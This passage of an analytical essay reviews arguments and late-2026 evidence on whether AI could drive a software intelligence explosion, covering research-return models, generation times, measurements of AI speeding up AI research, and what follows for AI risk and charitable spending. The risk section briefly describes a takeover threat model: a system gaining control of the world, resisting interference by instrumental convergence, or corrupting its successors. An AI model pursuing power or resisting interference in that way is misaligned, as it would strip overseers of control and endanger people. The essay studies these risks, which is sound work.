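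Any estimate from past research is also hard to apply to a software intelligence explosion, because human researchers produced the past gains while their employers kept buying more computing power for experiments. If some of the progress came from that computing power, the simple ratio overstates the researchers' contribution. An r of 1.2 estimated this way might then fall below 1 once the hardware stopped growing, particularly if extra researchers are a poor substitute for large experiments, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates suggests.

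### Do copies of one AI add up?

Under the equation L = CA, doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the amount of research labour. The same reader thought this was a large assumption, because people bring different ideas, training and backgrounds to their work, while copies of an AI system are identical. The reader also noted that language models need exponentially more computing power for a linear gain in accuracy, so doubling a chatbot's thinking time does not make its answers twice as good.

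Kirk-Giannini replied that accuracy was the wrong comparison, because the purpose of running more copies is to work on more tasks in parallel, not to get a better answer to one task. He imagined a machine that could duplicate Ava, a talented researcher at a leading AI company. The copies would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain and develop new ones. Copying Ava might well be better than hiring more people, because the company would have to recruit from a limited pool of talent and the quality of its recruits would fall.

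The reader accepted this for a couple of copies but not for a whole company of them. Every copy would have the same blind spots and biases, and scientific progress usually depends on collaboration and fierce disagreement between different people. The reader also doubted that five chatbots would propose research ideas five times as good as one chatbot's.

The disagreement can be put in terms of the model. Suppose that research labour grows as computing power times efficiency, raised to a power γ:

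L = (CA)^γ

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson take γ = 1 as their default. Kirk-Giannini conceded that this is not a conceptual truth, but was confident that γ would be close to 1 for AI systems as flexible as human researchers. With γ in the model, the condition for acceleration becomes γλ/β > 1. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, γ has to be greater than about 0.83, so each doubling of the number of copies has to add at least 78% to effective research labour, compared with 100% when γ = 1.

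So the objection could matter a lot when r is only slightly above 1, even if copies are nearly as useful as different people. If r is 2, γ can fall as low as 0.5. Ava's case is a good reason to doubt that copies are useless, but it doesn't show that the thousandth copy adds as much as the second. Developers could presumably train or instruct copies to work differently, which would weaken the objection. The reader's examples mostly concern chatbots as people use them now, so they are poor evidence about systems that can carry out whole research projects. To estimate γ, we would have to measure how much research large groups of AI agents produce as they grow.

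### Better AI or just more of it

Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, also points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that counting researchers in this way makes enough weak researchers equivalent to any strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates progress in capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from progress in efficiency (how much AI research each unit of computing power supplies on those tasks).

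In Tadepalli's model, efficiency and capability cannot replace each other. If only efficiency improves, the company gets ever more AI labour for the tasks AI can already do, but the tasks left to people become a bottleneck. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. A software intelligence explosion therefore needs the returns to both to exceed 1.

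The return to efficiency is the counterpart of r in the simpler model. It measures how many times the supply of AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The return to capability measures how many times a ceiling doubles, namely the most research the company could produce if AI labour were unlimited. With a human staff L and a share α of tasks that AI can do, this ceiling is

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

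where σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between research tasks. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. If AI could do nine-tenths of the tasks, the ceiling would be about 370 times what the staff could produce alone. With σ at 0, it would be only ten times. The ceiling can keep rising even if AI never takes over the last human task, so this model does not need full automation for progress to accelerate.

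To estimate capability, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons, which have doubled every four to seven months, with figures on how long research tasks take people. He assumes that the lengths of the long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, so each doubling of the time horizon brings the same fraction of the remaining tasks within reach. For efficiency, he relies mainly on published estimates of how quickly the computing power AI software needs to do the same thing falls.

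| Kind of progress | Estimated return | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Both central estimates exceed 1, but both intervals extend well below it. Tadepalli then ran simulations that drew a value for each uncertain input and checked whether both conditions held. A software intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of them. This percentage depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, and he says the precise number is not his main result.

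He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. The capability estimate rests on a generous reading of time horizons, which count a task as within reach if AI completes it half the time. It also depends on σ, but if only σ changed, to a value close to 0, the central estimate would still be about 1.35.

There is much less room for slow progress in efficiency. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of about ten. According to Tadepalli, learning the true rate would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

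A return of 1.07 would also produce very little acceleration. In the simple model with λ = 0.6, each doubling would take about 97% as long as the last. If the first doubling took a year, a thousandfold gain in efficiency would take about 8.9 years, compared with ten years at a constant pace. The same gain would take about four years at the top of Tadepalli's interval and about 240 years at the bottom. So even if the central estimate is right, it supports growth only slightly faster than exponential over that range, not the sudden explosion that Good and Bostrom had in mind.

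Tadepalli's calculation includes the computing power used to run AI researchers but not the computing power that experiments and training need. Too little for either could prevent an explosion in cases that he counts as successes in his simulations, so 49% is probably too high an estimate of the chance that software alone could sustain one.

The model also cannot predict how far an explosion would go. It assumes that the relationships between technology, capability and efficiency stay the same at every level, so nothing in the model slows an explosion once it starts.

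## Is a weaker version of the hypothesis more credible, and would it matter?

An r barely above 1 gives little reason to expect growth to last through a thousandfold rise in intelligence. But AI could become dangerous long before that. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson therefore separate two versions of the hypothesis. The strong version predicts sustained explosive growth, while the weak version predicts only a period of rapid progress once AI can contribute to AI research. They argue that the weak version has better arguments for it and faces weaker objections, yet is "nearly as worrisome" for AI safety.

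The weak version is at least as probable as the strong one, because the strong version implies it. Most of Thorstad's objections are also weaker over a short period, since ideas have less time to get harder to find and physical limits are further off. Bottlenecks still matter, but even if they limit research to a tenfold speedup, progress could still be rapid. The abstract of a talk called *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but defends the idea that self-improvement could bring safety-relevant changes in a short time.

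Thorstad is unimpressed by the weaker version. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview recorded in October 2025 for the podcast Into AI Safety, he describes it as the claim that AI will improve, but not at an accelerating rate and not to orders of magnitude beyond people. He calls this "an entirely different claim" and accuses its defenders of using the word "weak" to back away from what they used to say.

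He is right that Good, Chalmers and Bostrom all predicted much more than a period of rapid progress, so evidence for the weak version does not show that their arguments succeed. But the weak version could still be true and important, and his description of it leaves out the word "rapid", even though the speed is what makes it worrying. "Rapid" needs a number before anyone can test the claim. Ord suggests a useful one, which is that AI might make research ten times faster, so that each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. He thinks that would be dangerous even if the curve of progress kept its old shape.

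### Why each round has to get shorter

Ord also argues against the most extreme form of the strong version. The growth equation in the last section treats feedback as instant, so that any gain in software immediately speeds up the next. But developers have to design and train a better system before it can help with its successor. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time.

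If each generation takes a fixed time, capability can't become infinite at a finite date, because only a limited number of generations fit in before that date and each adds a finite amount. Suppose each generation adds the square of current capability. Capability then grows doubly exponentially, which is enormously fast but still finite on every date. It would reach infinity at a finite date only if the same rule were applied continuously.

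Reaching infinity in a finite time takes infinitely many rounds, so the rounds have to shrink fast enough for their total length to be finite. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to two years. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but not fast enough, because their total grows without limit. If the rounds do shrink fast enough, the gains don't have to grow, and adding the same fixed amount each time is sufficient.

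In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a process that meets this condition. Its doubling times are two years, then one, then half a year, the same as in Yudkowsky's later example. The table shows what happens to Solomonoff's process if each round has a minimum length.

| Shortest possible round | Time to a thousandfold gain | Growth per year once rounds reach the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
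| No minimum | Just under 4 years | Infinite at 4 years |
| 1 month | 4.3 years | About 4,100-fold |
| 3 months | 5.3 years | 16-fold |
| 1 year | 11 years | 2-fold |

Any minimum round length rules out infinite growth, but a three-month minimum delays the thousandfold gain by only about 15 months. Thorstad's definition of the hypothesis requires lasting growth, not infinite growth, so Ord's result does not refute the strong version. It shifts the question to how short the rounds can get and how long the gains continue.

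Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades. Improving pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software scaffold around itself in seconds, but the scaffold is a small part of what makes a system good at research, and the gains would probably soon run out if the model stayed the same.

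He finds it plausible that AI capability will first grow exponentially at the pace of human research, and that the growth rate will then climb as AI takes over more of the work and the rounds of improvement get shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth would settle into a new and much faster exponential, then flatten out as capability approaches some ceiling. Whether this counts as the strong or the weak version of the hypothesis depends on how high the ceiling is, which nobody knows.

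Ord's analysis also implies that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, no finite stretch of data can show whether growth will explode, because slow growth in one stretch can be made up for in another. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and the pattern continued, capability would still be finite on every date, even though those first months look like the start of a hyperbola. This supports Thorstad's objection to short records, but it also means that a slow year would not refute the hypothesis.

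### Has AI progress already sped up?

Several measurements from late 2026 suggest faster progress. A feedback loop could explain this, but so could a one-time improvement in methods or more computing power.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at a leading company. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

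Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the present speed-up, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If that estimate is right, it is direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research.

But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses of the data, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't check which one fits best.

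One alternative is a change in training methods. A recent post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that the pseudonymous blogger began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress on the ECI also roughly doubled in speed in 2024. Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length, arrived at that time. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up then but a similar one in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same benefit later. Few people credited AI assistance for OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

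Another possibility is that the level jumped with Anthropic's larger Mythos models. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump alone does not fit the data, but a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits quite well. Allowing for a jump therefore reduces the estimated increase in speed but does not eliminate it.

A feedback loop requires AI to speed up research and the resulting better AI to speed it up further. METR's findings are decent evidence for the first step, but the second requires a rate that keeps rising, which a single change of slope can't show.

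OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how much the company's researchers use AI agents, what they use them for, and what they produce. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for running models. OpenAI still describes people as central to the work.

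These figures show that AI is contributing more to research, but not how much faster research is going. If agents did 46% of all the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.85 times as fast. But 46% is a success rate on tasks of one length, so the real share of the work could be quite different. The success rate can also double only once more before it reaches 100%, so it will soon stop being useful as a measure of acceleration.

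The steepest change is in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. The loss on the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

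More computing power may be part of the reason. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks that gains in computing efficiency are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. A software feedback loop would produce efficiency gains, but people can produce them too.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and then use computing power it already had. In that case the steep fall is mostly a company catching up. gw does not claim that this is certainly true, but thinks it is the explanation that others have to beat. That seems fair for a break this sudden, since a feedback loop would more naturally produce a gradual bend.

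A sevenfold acceleration in loss also does not mean a sevenfold acceleration in what AI can do, because loss is only one ingredient of capability. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note on why OpenAI's loss has broken from its earlier trend when two broader indices of capability have not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

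Thorstad's objection to relying on short records applies to all of this evidence when it is used to support the strong version. The objection is weaker against the weak version, which needs the faster pace to last only a few years. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Still, a doubling is much smaller than Ord's tenfold speed-up.

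Knowing generation times would help here, and Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report them. gw roughly estimates that five to six months passed between two of OpenAI's recent large models, and that the largest training runs take three to four months. If those runs can't get much shorter, pretraining will keep generation times closer to the table's three-month row than to its one-month row.

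### What follows for AI risk

The singularity hypothesis is the first step in what Thorstad calls the Bostrom–Yudkowsky argument, the best-known argument that AI threatens humanity's existence. If AI improves explosively, one system may get so far ahead that it gains control of the world before anyone can respond. Two further claims are meant to show that it might use this control badly. The orthogonality thesis is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many different goals give a system reason to gain power and resist interference.

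Without the hypothesis, it does not follow that one system would suddenly take the lead or that it would have extraordinary abilities. Thorstad praises recent attempts to argue for existential risk without a singularity, but he sets three requirements they must meet.

They have to show that AI could gain dominance even though slower progress gives rivals time to compete and people time to learn. They also have to show that less extraordinary systems could cause an existential catastrophe, which means destroying humanity or permanently ruining its prospects. Thorstad notes that even using every nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of that. If the danger is distant, they also have to explain why people should act now, even though today's safety research may not fit future systems and later generations will know more and have more money.

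The weak version helps the argument meet the dominance and urgency hurdles. If AI research went ten times faster, a company's three-month lead would equal two and a half years of research at the old pace. Rivals would speed up too, but they would have little time to close the gap. The urgency hurdle concerns distant threats, and this one seems less distant because AI is already doing part of the research at leading companies.

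The weak version does much less to show that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Making a decade of progress in one year leads to the same capabilities sooner, and somebody still has to show that those capabilities are enough to destroy humanity. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons might be enough, but Thorstad thinks this needs far more detailed argument. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's claim that the weak version is "nearly as worrisome" is persuasive about losing time to react, but it doesn't by itself establish that the outcome could be as bad.

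Lost time is a serious problem, though. Ord expects self-improvement to speed up AI capabilities more than safety research, company decision-making or society's ability to understand what is happening. Larger jumps between models would leave fewer chances to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. A single system with bad goals could also corrupt all its successors. AI might speed up safety research as well, but institutions that have to deliberate can't easily work ten times faster.

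Oversight already lags behind AI development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review was published in November, almost four months after the models it assessed. If progress were ten times faster, four months would contain over three years of progress at the old pace.

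Senior people at the companies share the worry. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that self-improvement without human oversight must not happen while alignment is so uncertain. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

Other researchers worry without necessarily expecting an explosion. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Sixteen expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, most often because of limited computing power, so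 at least eleven did both. That overlap fits the weak version of the hypothesis better than the strong one. Seventeen feared that AI development would outrun people's ability to understand or control it.

The sample is small and probably skewed. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and recruited ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and a training programme for AI safety researchers. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics were more sceptical. Company researchers attributed the difference to their first-hand experience of rapid progress, and sceptics attributed it to the companies' incentive to exaggerate for investors. Both explanations could be partly right, so the study is better evidence of what researchers fear than of what will happen.

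### Where should the money go?

In the Into AI Safety interview, Thorstad says he cares about the hypothesis largely because of its effect on charitable spending. He thinks effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, has moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year, perhaps billions, towards AI safety and away from work that saves a life for about $5,000. He would rather see more spent on poverty and global health, where people know what works. He also complains that "AI safety" has come to mean existential risk, so money rarely reaches problems such as military AI. He acknowledges that funders linked to effective altruism have supported his work.

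"Billions" looks too high for AI safety alone. The podcast's host, Jacob Haimes, estimated total philanthropic spending on it at about $180 million in 2024. At $5,000 per life saved, that would still be enough to save 36,000 lives.

Thorstad also thinks that people who abandon the singularity hypothesis often bring it back without noticing. Many who give priority to the long-term future believe in a "time of perils", meaning that existential risk is high now but will soon fall by four or five orders of magnitude and stay low. They need this belief because, if the risk were 20% in every century, humanity could expect to survive about four more centuries, and removing this century's risk entirely would raise that to only five. If the risk instead fell ten-thousandfold after this century, removing this century's risk would add about 10,000 expected centuries. When Thorstad asks why the risk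 should fall so far, the most popular answer is that superintelligent AI will protect us, and he says this answer depends on a singularity.

This is a strong objection to that answer, but it applies only to the case for protecting the distant future. Protecting people alive today is a separate reason to care. With about eight billion people in the world, spending $180 million on safety would match Thorstad's alternative if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by about one in 220,000. Low credence in a singularity doesn't show that safety work reduces the risk by less than this. But there is good evidence that malaria nets save lives, and nobody has comparable evidence for how much a year of safety spending reduces the risk.
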